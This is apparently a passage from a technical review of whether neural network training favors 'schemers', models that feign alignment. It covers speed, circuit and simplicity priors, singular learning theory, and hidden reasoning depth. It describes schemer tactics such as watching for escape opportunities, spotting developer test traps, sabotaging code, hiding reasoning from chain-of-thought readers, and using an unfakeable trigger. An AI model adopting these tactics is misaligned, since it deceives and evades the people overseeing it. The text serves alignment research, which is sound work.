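The addition results refute a count that weights all functions equally, but nobody in the exchange defends one. Hubinger's count over programs is consistent with those results. Applying it to schemers, however, requires knowing that the bias of real training follows program length and that training returns programs in proportion to their weight. It also requires knowing whether a model's goal can vary independently of the rest of the model, and how many other goals earn the same reward. The argument then depends mostly on the simplicity prior, and counting only adds up the weight of many individually improbable goals.

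A count over weight settings is closer to what training searches. It requires estimating how much of the low-loss region of weight space schemers occupy, and determining whether SGD lands in different parts of that region in proportion to their size. Researchers can measure such proportions for small functions by sampling random networks, but nobody in this dispute offers an estimate for anything as complicated as a schemer.

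The hazy argument assumes the least about training. It is a reason to investigate scheming, but it can't distinguish a 1% probability of scheming from a 50% one. Direct evidence about whether training favors schemers should replace it as soon as any is available.

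## Penalties on computation time and circuit size

A schemer has to reason that behaving well serves its goal, while a model with the goal its trainers intended can skip this step. Even if this reasoning needs hardly any extra weights, it takes computation each time the schemer does it. A bias against computation would therefore disfavor schemers, and several alignment writers have hoped that it would outweigh the bias toward simple goals.

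### What scheming costs

Carlsmith divides the extra reasoning into three kinds. A schemer has to decide to do well in training. It also has to keep checking whether it could now escape or take power, without falling for fake opportunities that its developers set up as tests. In the meantime, it may try to undermine human control, for example by hiding flaws in the code it writes, and it then has to conceal what it did.

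The people most worried about schemers tend to expect all of this to be easy. Carlsmith finds that plausible for the decision to do well in training, but less so for the checking, which he compares to deciding whether to commit a crime in a surveillance state where the police constantly stage temptations and control much of what you hear. A schemer that is too cautious gives people time to fix the problem. If it puts too much effort into checking, it does worse at its task, and training penalizes it.

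He then estimates the cost of the decision alone. Suppose a network has 1,000 layers and can do fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If deciding to cooperate takes at least ten steps, and the model does nothing useful for its task until it finishes them, then

computation lost: 10 / 10,000 = 0.1%

parameters saved by a simpler goal: 10^6 / 10^12 = 0.0001%

The second line uses the larger of his two estimates of what a simple goal saves, which favors the schemer. He still concludes that the extra reasoning probably matters more than the simpler goal. But he calls the calculation hazy and thinks both effects could easily disappear in the noise from other choices, such as when developers stop training.

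The comparison also assumes that a percentage of computation matters about as much as the same percentage of parameters. This is a fair guess on the capacity reading, where both are scarce and a network could use either to lower its loss. If training instead follows a prior over programs, the result depends on how many bits of program length carry the same penalty as a given amount of computation time.

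### The exchange rate between time and length

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* compares an honest model with two kinds of schemer:

| Model | What it stores | What it works out in each episode |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | the trainers' goal, or a close proxy | how to achieve it |
| Simple schemer | its own simple goal | why to cooperate, what the trainers want, and how to achieve that |
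| Fast schemer | both goals and a test for whether training is over | the result of the test, and how to achieve the goal it selects |

The fast schemer might check for the prime factors of a number too large for present computers to factor, which trainers couldn't fake. This schemer is both longer and slower than the honest model, so it loses under any mixture of the two penalties. The simple schemer is shorter than the honest model but slower, so which one wins depends on the exchange rate between the penalties. The post argues that storing a fact usually incurs a smaller penalty than deriving it again, because a search has to consider wrong answers. It presents this as a vague intuition and invites better estimates from readers.

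The intuition fails for the best-known way of combining the two penalties, which adds a program's length to the base-2 logarithm of its running time. Storing a k-bit fact adds k bits to the length. Finding the fact by trying all 2^k possibilities also adds about k bits to the total, because it multiplies the running time by about 2^k at most, provided each trial takes no longer than the rest of the computation. Any search that is better than blind trial and error therefore adds a smaller penalty than storage.

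The result is even more lopsided with Carlsmith's figures, where ten extra steps in 10,000 add a penalty of log2(1.001), or about 0.0014 bits. That hardly changes the 128-to-1 odds in favor of a schemer whose goal has a label 7 bits shorter. Scheming would have to make the model 128 times slower to cancel the 7 bits.

A prior could penalize time much more heavily, but Hubinger warns in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that a strong enough time penalty just produces a lookup table of the training data. Even a milder penalty can favor rules that skip computation needed outside training. Suppose a model learns to predict balls bouncing in a box, and in training the balls only hit their near neighbors. Checking every pair for collisions takes more time than checking neighbors, so a speed prior favors checking only neighbors, which fails once the balls start to mix.

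A circuit has to contain gates for every step it might carry out. Suppose the schemer's extra reasoning takes 1,000 gates and its simpler goal saves 7 (both figures are invented), so its circuit is 993 gates larger than the honest one. Each extra gate at least halves a circuit's weight under the circuit prior, so the odds against this schemer are at least 2^993 to 1. In these examples, penalties on length and logarithmic time still favor the schemer, and only the penalty on circuit size favors the honest model.

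### Can the smallest circuit be a schemer?

Christiano's *Open question* (2018) asks whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", his word for a program with goals of its own that makes good predictions only while that serves those goals. He suspected that it could not. If a daemon does complex reasoning to answer "Should I predict well?", a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and go straight to "yes". That circuit would solve the problem equally well and could never decide to stop predicting well.

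This is hard to turn into a proof. The natural method is to show how to build a smaller circuit from any daemon, but the parts of a circuit may be tangled together. In the extreme case, a daemon could be cryptographically obfuscated, and then no efficient procedure would find the smaller circuit. That circuit might still exist, so obfuscation rules out one kind of proof without disproving the conjecture. Christiano didn't think the question mattered much in itself, since almost all realistic learning methods are strongly biased toward simplicity anyway, but he hoped that answering it would produce useful ideas.

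Hubinger gave a conditional answer in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). His construction goes as follows.

1. Take N tasks so varied that the smallest circuit with an average score of at least B first searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and then runs it. The tasks might have the form "classify this image according to these training examples", which people solve by training a model.
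2. Assume that on at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Combine the tasks into one. Each episode starts in a randomly chosen task, with equal chances for all, and stays in it to the end. If V_i(c) is the score of circuit c on task i, its score on the combined task is

 V(c) = (1/N) Σ V_i(c)

4. A circuit therefore scores at least B on the combined task exactly when it averages at least B on the original N. The smallest such circuit is the same in both cases, and by the second assumption it is deceptive on part of the combined task.

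The construction relies on the idea that the fastest way to search for a policy does not generally find the fastest policy. A quick search is likely to find policies that are easy to specify, and Hubinger expects those to be deceptive, based on the usual simplicity arguments. Penalizing circuit size favors a small search algorithm, but that algorithm may itself favor simple policies. The inner search would have to penalize computation too, an unsolved problem that Hubinger calls "forwarding the guarantee".

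A commenter noticed that the algebra doesn't rely on anything specific to deception, so the same proof would work for any other property. The proof also doesn't need the circuit to perform a search. The last two steps show only that a set of tasks can be repackaged as a single task, so the conclusion depends entirely on the first two assumptions.

The first assumption drew the most criticism. A critic argued that if the smallest circuit leaves out unnecessary reasoning about deception, it should also leave out the search and contain the finished policy. Hubinger replied that this argument fails when there are enough tasks. For example, if a learning procedure takes a million gates and each stored policy takes 1,000, storing the policies takes more gates once there are more than 1,000 tasks. The critic accepted that a plain lookup table would eventually be too large, but still expected the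 best circuit to consist of very good shortcuts for the particular problems, with no general search.

The circuit also needs enough gates to run whatever policy it finds, so a wasteful policy can require a larger circuit. But the hardest task determines how many gates the circuit needs, which may leave room for a wasteful policy on easier tasks. Paul Colognese made a similar point about time limits, according to the review *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*. If a penalty applies only to a program's longest run, the program can use the spare time on easy inputs for something harmful. A penalty on average running time discourages this on every input.

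In 2022 Hubinger still considered a penalty on circuit size a possible way to rule out deceptive alignment. Two years later, in his exchange with Belrose, he wrote that he no longer thought a circuit prior might do this. He didn't explain the change there, and said he now expected more from experiments than from theory on this question. His 2019 argument supports the conclusion that a preference for small circuits can't guarantee honesty on every task, but it gives no reason to think that the smallest circuit for a typical task is a schemer.

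Belrose objected to the whole approach because deep learning searches over the weights of a single circuit, not over circuits of different sizes. That circuit's structure, size and running time are all fixed.

### A fixed number of layers

In a single forward pass, a language model sends its input through all its layers to produce the next token (a word or part of one). The model runs every layer, whether or not they are all needed, so an honest model and a schemer with the same architecture take the same time. If they also have the same loss, a penalty on running time can't favor one over the other.

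The number of layers does set a ceiling. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures it as the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the one before, with no readable text in between. This chain has at most 4,490 operations in the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models and 11,662 in the largest. These limits are close to Carlsmith's guess of 10,000, but they count single operations such as additions and multiplications, and one step of reasoning could use many of those. A schemer's ten steps might therefore take up much more than 0.1% of a pass.

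A limit on the number of layers works like a limit on a program's longest run. A schemer that needs every layer for a hard task has none left for its own reasoning, but on an easy task it can use the spare layers for this without raising the loss. It may also be able to reason in parallel with the task, or reason once and reuse the conclusion at later tokens. Carlsmith acknowledges that parallel processing and memory both weaken his estimate. Competition for weights and layers still penalizes the extra reasoning, but only while either is scarce.

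Training that keeps weights small might favor small circuits even in a network with ample computation time and size. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, studies residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. He proves that a weighted sum of the sizes of the weights roughly tracks the number of gates in the smallest circuit that approximates the same function. But minimizing this sum only guarantees a circuit no larger than about the square of the smallest possible size. If a million gates are enough, the guarantee allows about a trillion, so it doesn't rule out a schemer that needs an extra thousand gates. Jacot also hasn't proved that gradient descent reaches the minimum.

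The result changes if a network applies the same layers repeatedly. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves that the smallest possible total weight of such a network tracks program length instead, since repeated steps reuse the same weights. Language models do something similar when they reason in text, because every new token goes through the same layers. If small weights have the same effect there, training would be biased toward short programs however long they run, which is the bias most favorable to schemers. The theorem covers only networks with the smallest possible weights, so it doesn't establish this for trained language models.

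### Reasoning written out in tokens

Reasoning in text, known as chain of thought, lets a model do more computation than fits in one forward pass. Each token adds another pass, so the model can reason for as long as its developers let it write. But a plan too long for one pass has to go through the text, where people may be able to read it. This makes long deliberation about scheming easier to catch, although it doesn't make training less likely to produce it. A schemer whose reasoning fits within a single pass doesn't have to write any of it down.

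Other designs allow models to do more hidden reasoning. In a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from token to token, the longest hidden chain grows with the length of the text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that drafts a block of text and revises it in up to 48 steps. If people can read the intermediate drafts, its longest hidden chain is 1.1 times as long as that of a comparable ordinary model. If they can't, it is roughly 48 times as long in the worst case, and about a third of that in normal use. Training also affects whether text stays readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that much heavier training on problem solving could make written reasoning harder to interpret. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a standard that developers can apply before training begins. Under this standard, a step can still count as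 readable after ordinary reinforcement learning.

Developers can also charge for tokens directly. In reinforcement learning, the reward might be

reward = task score − λ × number of tokens

where λ is the price of a token. An honest model and a schemer with equal task scores no longer tie if the schemer writes more. With λ = 0.001, for instance, 20 tokens about whether to cooperate cost it 0.02 of reward. This is much closer to a penalty on average running time than anything in a single forward pass. But the schemer can avoid the charge by reasoning within a pass, or by storing the conclusion "do well in training" in its weights. Carlsmith points out that a stored conclusion takes up space much as a goal does, and that training might then keep the conclusion and discard the goal that led to it, which would leave a model that no longer schemes. If the model has a memory that lasts across episodes,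 it can reason once and spread the cost over all of them.

A length penalty doesn't necessarily shorten a model's reasoning. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) compares training with and without one. Without the penalty, the reasoning stayed about the same length while the final answers grew rapidly, apparently because longer answers earned more reward. With the penalty, the answers were shorter but the reasoning grew. The experiment didn't test for scheming, but the model trained with the penalty did more of the deliberation that a speed penalty is supposed to discourage.

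## Theorems that link network weights to program length

The arguments about reporters and schemers compare programs by length, but gradient descent adjusts weights. Several researchers have tried to prove a connection between weights and program length. They have proved a good deal about ideal learners and about the smallest weights that compute a function, but very little about gradient descent.

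### A bound for Bayesian learning on weights

In *From SLT to AIT* (2025), Lucius Bushnaq proves a bound on the prediction error of a learner that considers every setting of a network's weights at once. SLT is singular learning theory, which describes Bayesian learning on networks, and AIT is algorithmic information theory, which studies program length.

Bushnaq starts with programs. Take all bit strings of one fixed length, give them equal probability, and stop each program when it exceeds a limit on time or memory. As in Hubinger's count of bit strings, the unused bits are free to vary, so a program of C bits gets a share of at least about 2^(−C). Bayesian updating then gives a guarantee much like Solomonoff's. For every program p that runs within the limits,

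total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of p + length of p

with everything in bits. Because of the limits, the mixture may fail on patterns that take too long to compute. It does well only if some affordable program predicts the data well. Switching to another universal machine adds the length of a simulator and requires more time and memory.

He then replaces programs with weights. The learner begins with a uniform distribution over a bounded region of weight space. After each example, it reweights every setting by the probability that the setting gave to the correct yes-or-no label. Choose any setting w*, and let V be the set of settings whose log-probabilities match those of w* to within ε bits on every possible input. Define

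C(w*, ε) = log2(volume of the whole region / volume of V)

The probability that the learner gives to all the labels together is an average over the region. Leaving out everything outside V can only lower it, and a setting inside V loses at most ε bits more per label than w* does. After n labels, therefore,

total loss of the learner ≤ total loss of w* + C(w*, ε) + nε

Suppose V takes up 2^(−1000) of the region and ε is 0.001. After 100,000 labels, the learner's total loss exceeds that of w* by at most 1,100 bits, or 0.011 bits per label.

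Unlike most theorems about learning, Bushnaq's doesn't assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training inputs, because the settings in V have to agree on all inputs. For example, if a network learns from photographs of animals outdoors and then has to classify photographs of animals indoors, the bound covers the whole sequence of photographs.

But the bound limits only the total loss, and it assumes that the learner keeps receiving correct labels. If two rules fit the outdoor photographs equally well, the learner may incur most of its 1,000 bits of loss after moving indoors. Similarly, an honest model and a schemer fit the training data equally well, so the learner can satisfy the bound while putting nearly all its weight on the schemer until the schemer first misbehaves.

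### From volumes to programs

Bushnaq's bound uses a volume of weight space where Solomonoff's uses a program length. He states two conjectures to connect them. The first is that a learner that uses programs does almost as well as one that uses a network, since a program can simulate the network, and he guesses that something like this is true. The second is the converse, which would mean that functions with short programs take up large volumes of weight space. He thinks this is false for networks in general, because his proof applies to any function with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and he doubts that random polynomials behave much like random programs.

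A transformer, the design behind most language models, is a better candidate because it can simulate a universal machine when it reasons in text. The obvious proof stores a program in the network's neurons and relies on a shorter program leaving more of them unused. But each unused neuron still adds to the description, because it needs a strongly negative bias to stay silent, and its other weights can vary only as long as they don't overwhelm that bias.

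An early version of the construction needed f × (9/2 + 5d/2) bits of weights for each bit of program, where f is the number of bits that store one weight and d is the number of values the network passes between layers at each token. With f = 16 and d = 1,000, that is 40,072 bits of weights per bit of program. Bushnaq hoped to reduce the factor in parentheses to 1, but he has not proved that this is possible.

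Even if both conjectures held, volumes and program lengths would agree only to within the size of the simulators, as with any change of programming language. That discrepancy could easily cancel a schemer's advantage of 7 or 50 bits.

Musat's theorem about networks that apply the same layers repeatedly has a similar limitation. It compares the smallest total weight needed to compute a function, in suitable units, with K / log2 K, where K is the length of the function's shortest program in bits. Their ratio approaches 1 as K grows, but their difference may still grow. The theorem therefore can't be used to rank two functions whose shortest programs are about a million bits long and differ in length by 50 bits.

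Musat also investigated whether random weights favor short programs, with partly negative results. If weights are drawn independently, then as networks get larger, either networks with small weights become vanishingly rare or almost none of the networks ever output anything. In the first case, the networks might still favor short programs for some other reason.

Researchers could also deliberately add a preference for short programs. Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, prove that suitable training objectives exist for transformers. Minimizing such an objective compresses any dataset as well as possible, up to a constant, as the limits on computing resources rise. They warn that these objectives may be hard to optimize, so gradient descent might not reach the minimum.

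### Gradient descent is a different algorithm

Lucius Bushnaq had sketched the connection earlier in slides for a talk, which he published with his colleagues' criticisms. The main objection in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, by Bushnaq, Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob, is that gradient descent searches locally, while a Bayesian learner compares all settings of the weights at once.

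Their example is parity, a short rule that ordinary training struggles to find. Suppose each input has 100 yes-or-no values, and the label indicates whether an odd number of the values in some hidden subset are "yes". There are 2^100 possible subsets. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so a Bayesian learner needs only slightly more than 100 examples, and simple linear algebra can find the answer too. But a guess that is wrong about just one member of the subset matches the correct rule on exactly half of all inputs, no better than chance. Gradient descent therefore gets almost no indication that a guess is close.

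Vaintrob concludes that training favors efficient solutions only among small changes to what the network already has. Training can find a solution only if a path leads to it from a typical starting point, with each step learnable from the one before. He expects the solutions it finds to be more modular than the most efficient one. Bushnaq agreed, and called his slides a "simplified 0-th order toy story".

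Hänni also doubted that Bayesian learning on weights generalizes as well as ordinary training does. In a rough calculation with Vaintrob, which he warned might be wrong, the way extremely wide networks learned functions of yes-or-no inputs resembled fitting a polynomial. He thought it was more natural to compare ordinary networks to circuits than to programs, because a short program can run for so long that no small circuit computes the same function.

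Another critic questioned the step from sums over programs to integrals over weights. In Solomonoff's theory, each program has a positive prior probability, so the penalty for not knowing the right program in advance stays fixed as data accumulates. In a continuous weight space, any single point has zero prior probability, and the standard approximation for a model with k parameters gives a penalty of about (k/2) log2 n, which grows with the number of examples n. The prior contributes only a constant to this penalty, so a preference for short programs that enters through the prior may matter very little once there is enough data.

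That approximation also fails for most networks. It assumes every small change to the best weights changes the network's predictions, but the weights can usually move in some directions without affecting them. Singular learning theory handles these degenerate cases by replacing k/2 with the learning coefficient, which can differ from one function to another.

Bushnaq's later proof avoids the approximation by fixing the tolerance ε in advance, but some growth remains. If ε stays fixed, the term nε grows with the data, and if ε shrinks as data arrive, V shrinks and C(w*, ε) rises. Computers store weights with finite precision, which turns the integral back into a sum, but with realistic amounts of data the learner may still behave as if the weights were continuous.

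### Networks trained to imitate Solomonoff induction

Training data is an easier way to give a network a simplicity prior. *Learning Universal Predictors* trained networks to predict the output of programs run on universal machines. A network that minimizes its average loss on such data has to predict as a mixture of those programs would. The paper's results suggested that networks can learn general prediction strategies this way.

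The experiment shows what a network can learn, but not which solutions gradient descent tends to find. The preference for short programs came from how the researchers generated the data. If they had used mostly long programs, the same training would have pushed the network toward a different mixture. The experiment therefore doesn't help answer the alignment question of which solution training finds when several fit the data equally well.

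Real networks also only approximate the ideal mixture, and Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove how much this can matter. Let η be the number of bits by which a network's expected total loss on the training mixture exceeds the minimum. In an environment with prior weight w, its total squared prediction error is at most of the order of

log2(1/w) + η/w

The proof that the second term is unavoidable uses an opening sequence to which the mixture assigns a very low probability. If that probability is 2^(−40) and η is 0.001, a network could guess at random for about 1.1 billion steps after this opening, predict perfectly everywhere else, and raise its expected loss by no more than 0.001 bits. The extra error, averaged over environments by prior weight, is only of the order of η.

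Li and Teng also cover the cases in between. If no environment is more than B times as likely in use as in training, the average error is at most on the order of log2 B + Bη. With B = 1,000 and η = 0.001, the bound is about 11, up to a constant factor. The guarantee is much weaker for situations that training almost never includes, such as a real opportunity for an AI system to escape. Even if the ideal predictor would behave well there, a network with nearly the same training loss might not.

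### The missing theorem about individual models

None of these results explains why a preference for simple models should lead to correct predictions. Classical learning theory applies to classes of models that are not flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels. With enough data, the error of a model from such a class on the training set is probably close to its error on new examples from the same source. But modern networks can fit even random labels almost perfectly, so the class of functions they can learn is too flexible for this result to apply. In newer explanations, training picks a simple model from a very flexible class. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that no theorem comparable to the classical ones explains why a preference for simple models should lead to correct predictions.

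Some bounds do seem to apply to individual models. Suppose we fix a description language before seeing the data, and a model with a description of at most L bits fits n random examples perfectly. With 99% confidence, its error rate on new examples from the same source is then at most about

(L ln 2 + ln 100) / n

For a 10,000-bit model and a million examples, the bound is 0.7%. Musat uses the size of a looped network's weights to derive bounds of this type.

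The guarantee works because few models can have short descriptions in any one language. Someone could assign short descriptions to a small set of bizarre functions and get the same guarantee for them. The theorem doesn't explain why a model with a short description in our preferred language should fit real data. Sterkenburg and colleagues make this objection to the best-known bounds on individual networks, which they say depend on an assumption about the learning problem. They consider several justifications for that assumption, such as that the world is simple or that people collect data in ways that make simple patterns easy to find, but endorse none of them.

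Hubinger's argument requires only that training favors simple models. Like other alignment arguments, it does not depend on those models being right. A guarantee that they will be right on new examples from the same source would not count against it, since a schemer could be right on those examples too.

The lack of a theorem connecting simplicity to generalization weakens one reason to believe that training prefers simple models. Hubinger takes the fact that networks generalize well as evidence that they learn simple patterns, but without such a theorem, good generalization shows only that the bias of training suits the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Teney and colleagues that traces the bias to ReLU, a function that neurons in many networks apply to their inputs. Teney and colleagues found the resulting networks nearly optimal for classifying images but inadequate for some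 other tasks, such as learning from tables. Someone who wants to predict schemers from a simplicity bias therefore has to measure the bias directly and show that schemers are simple in the same sense.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, defend a larger role for program length. They argue that past success can't justify a learner's bias, because inferring future success from it already requires a bias. They agree that simplicity means little without a choice of language, so they measure how accessible something is from the information one already has. A reader who has memorized *Hamlet*, for example, needs only the words "Text of Hamlet" to specify the whole play. They prove that a predictor can beat this version of Solomonoff induction only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data.

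Their theorem concerns an ideal that nobody can compute, and they say there is only preliminary evidence that current AI systems resemble it. If networks do resemble it, alignment arguments should measure program length relative to what a network has already learned. This would support Kirk's objection that an aligned model can simply point to a concept it has already learned.

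## Singular learning theory as a measure of complexity

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed singular learning theory over more than two decades. The theory measures a network's complexity through its weights, so it doesn't require a choice of programming language. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, which describes how fast the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the allowed loss falls. A lower coefficient means a simpler solution. Bushnaq's bound uses a similar volume, but at a fixed tolerance.

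### Weights that make no difference

The classical penalty of (d/2) log n, for d parameters and n examples, is very large for a large network. With a million weights and a million examples, it is about 6.9 per example in natural logarithms, three times the loss from guessing at random among ten categories. By that rule, random guessing would be preferable to training such a network, yet very large networks often predict well.

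Statisticians call a model regular if every change to its parameters affects what it computes, and singular otherwise. The classical penalty assumes a regular model, but neural networks are singular. For example, a ReLU neuron outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling the weights into the neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. If the outgoing weights are all zero, the incoming weights can take any value without changing the function. The best settings of the weights therefore form valleys instead of isolated points.

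A network with one neuron and two weights, a and b, shows how this affects complexity. Its output is a·tanh(bx), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that equals zero at zero. Suppose the correct function is tanh(x). Only the settings a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 compute it exactly. The settings whose loss is within a small ε of the minimum form a tiny ellipse around each of these two, and dividing ε by 100 also divides each ellipse's area by 100.

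Now suppose the correct output is always zero. Any setting with a = 0 or b = 0 computes this, so the nearly optimal settings form strips along two crossing lines. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 makes the strips only 10 times narrower. In general, the volume of nearly optimal settings is roughly

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the learning coefficient. (The formula omits a logarithmic factor that changes more slowly.) The coefficient is 1 for tanh(x) and 1/2 for the function that is always zero. Halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so each halving takes λ more bits to specify the weights. In a regular model λ is always d/2, which gives the classical penalty, but in a singular model it can be far smaller and depends on the function.

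### The free energy

Consider how a Bayesian learner treats a region of weight space whose best setting has an average loss of L. After n examples, settings whose loss exceeds L by much more than 1/n have lost most of their weight. The settings that still count have a volume of about (1/n)^λ, so the whole region has a weight of about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Watanabe's free energy is minus the logarithm of this weight:

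F ≈ nL + λ log n

The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. The first term of the free energy is the total loss on the data. The second is a penalty for how precisely the weights have to be set, and it grows slowly as more data make smaller errors noticeable.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.100 and a coefficient of 50, while solution B has a loss of 0.101 and a coefficient of 10. With natural logarithms, their free energies are:

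| Examples | Solution A | Solution B | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,461 | 1,102 | B |
| 100,000 | 10,576 | 10,215 | B |
| 527,000 | 53,359 | 53,359 | neither |
| 1,000,000 | 100,691 | 101,138 | A |

B has the lower free energy as long as n / log n is less than the difference in coefficients divided by the difference in loss, which is 40 / 0.001 = 40,000. This is true until n reaches about 530,000 examples. At 100,000 examples, the free energies differ by about 360, so the odds in favor of B, the less accurate solution, are e^360 to 1, or more than 10^156 to 1.

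If the losses are equal, the first terms cancel and the odds in favor of the solution with the lower coefficient are

n^(difference in λ) to 1

*Patterning* (2026) describes the coefficient as what determines which algorithm a Bayesian learner favors among those with equal loss. With a million examples, a difference of 1 between two algorithms' coefficients gives odds of a million to one, and a difference of 1/2 gives 1,000 to 1. Under Solomonoff's prior, by contrast, the odds between two programs that fit the data equally well stay the same however much data arrives. If an honest model and a schemer have the same training loss, even a small difference between their coefficients would strongly affect which one a Bayesian learner favors.

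### Estimating the coefficient in real networks

Mathematicians know exact learning coefficients for only a few kinds of model, such as deep linear networks, whose neurons just add up their weighted inputs. Recent work is slowly extending these results. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) covers models with two parameters, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives a formula for an upper limit on the coefficient in small networks. Neither result comes close to covering language models.

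Researchers therefore estimate a local version of the coefficient, which Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced for the neighborhood of a single trained network. Starting from the trained weights w*, the method takes a random walk that combines noise with steps down the slope of the loss. A penalty on distance keeps the walk near w*. The estimate is

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at w*)

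where β controls how strongly the loss restrains the walk. If the volume of nearly optimal weights grows as ε^λ, the average excess loss during an ideal walk is λ / (nβ), so multiplying by nβ recovers λ. A walk through a wide valley hardly raises the loss and gives a low estimate.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked this estimate during training in two settings and reports preliminary evidence that it is linked to changes in the networks' structure and behavior. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes studies in which small language models first learn which words tend to follow each other, then longer phrases, and later more complex patterns such as matching nested parentheses.

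Liam Carroll and colleagues studied a closer analogue of the example with A and B. They trained transformers on in-context linear regression, in which the network sees examples of a hidden linear rule and predicts the next output. According to Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, training first approached a general solution with a lower estimated coefficient, then moved to a memorizing solution with a higher one. The free energy formula would predict this order if more training steps had a similar effect to more data. But the order doesn't establish that the coefficient caused the switch, since gradient descent might reach the general solution first for other reasons.

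*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) relates the coefficient to description length. It considers a message that first specifies a network's function and then uses that function to encode the data. Functions that occupy a large volume of weight space get short descriptions. If the network can represent the true source of the data exactly, the message exceeds the ideal length by about λ log n, where λ is the coefficient and n is the number of data points. The coefficient is thus a kind of description length in which the network's architecture takes the place of the programming language.

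They then tested whether networks with lower estimated coefficients are easier to compress. They took checkpoints (copies saved during training) of the Pythia language models, which range from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, and rounded each weight to one of a limited number of values. They looked for the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. Models with higher estimated coefficients needed more values. Within each model, the relationship was nearly linear over long stretches of training, with R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit.

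This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the fits leave out some checkpoints and both quantities mostly rise during training. Plotting compressibility against the number of training steps gives similar curves, so the two quantities could line up without tracking each other closely. The other compression methods gave weaker support. When the researchers replaced large weight matrices with products of smaller ones, the relationship mostly held but flattened late in training for the largest model. Removing attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, gave results too irregular to compare.

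The size of the estimates is a more serious problem. Urdshals and colleagues report values in the hundreds for networks with millions to billions of weights, and call them unrealistic. Their formula for rounding, which ignores smaller terms, allows

bits per weight ≈ (λ / d) × log2(1 / ε)

With λ = 300, d = 6.9 billion and ε = 0.5, this comes to less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight, while choosing between two values takes a full bit. The estimates also change with β, although in theory they should not, and the one setting that theory recommends was too unstable to use. The researchers therefore mainly compare estimates from a single model during training, keeping the settings fixed. Such estimates can show that a network is becoming more complex, but they can't yet give the value of λ in the free energy formula for a language model.

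### What the theory leaves open

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalize. A Bayesian learner's inductive bias comes from its prior over weights and its parameter–function map, which determines the function that each setting of the weights computes. Watanabe's theorem implies that the learner eventually favors solutions with low learning coefficients for almost any choice of prior or map, but not that those solutions are simple in any ordinary sense.

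For example, suppose we add a fixed term to the one-neuron network's output, so that it computes tanh(x) + a·tanh(bx). The zero function now requires a = −1 and b = 1, or the reverse, so its coefficient is 1. Any setting with a = 0 or b = 0 computes tanh(x), so tanh(x) now has a coefficient of 1/2. The number of weights is the same and the theorem still applies, but the preference is now for tanh(x) over the zero function.

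Skalse's larger example is a model with 15 parameters that fits polynomials up to x⁴. He claims that the model favors x⁴ over x², though both pass through the same data point and x² seems the more natural guess. He explains generalization with the "kind of Bayesian" account from 2020, in which training favors functions with many weight settings. He thinks that once we assume low coefficients go with simple functions, the rest of singular learning theory is no longer needed to explain generalization.

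Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory and coauthored the Pythia study, accepted much of this in the discussion under Skalse's post. He agreed that someone could build a model in which the intuitively simpler function has the higher coefficient. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with so many parameters can generalize at all, but he said it gives no deep reason why neural networks in particular generalize on natural data.

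Murfet still thinks the theory makes the second question more manageable. For a Bayesian learner that can represent the truth, the expected error on new examples from the same source is about λ / n, or 0.005 per example with a coefficient of 50 and 10,000 examples. The question then narrows to why networks have low coefficients on natural data. Skalse agreed that this step was relevant but thought studying the parameter–function map directly would lead to an answer sooner.

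Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to the claim that the theory ignores the parameter–function map. He argued that the coefficient is defined in terms of the data distribution, the prior and the map together. He is correct, and the reversed preference in the one-neuron example depends on the map's role. But the definition doesn't by itself give the coefficient's value for a particular network.

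Another participant suggested why real networks might have the right kind of map. Suppose a network with three neurons generated the data, and we train one with four. The fourth neuron can copy one of the others, with the two sharing the output in any proportion, or its output weights can be zero while its input weights vary freely. These freedoms lower the coefficient, and they would disappear if all four neurons were necessary. Larger networks would therefore favor functions that smaller networks can compute. This preference is closer to a circuit prior than to Solomonoff's prior. Skalse replied that the argument explains generalization only if small networks are also a good match for the world. He agreed that low coefficients almost certainly correlate with simplicity in neural networks, so the remaining dispute is over how much of that correlation the theory explains.

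### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Watanabe's theorems describe Bayesian learning, not gradient descent. The free energy formula can't predict, for example, that gradient descent struggles with the parity task, because it compares solutions regardless of whether training can reach them.

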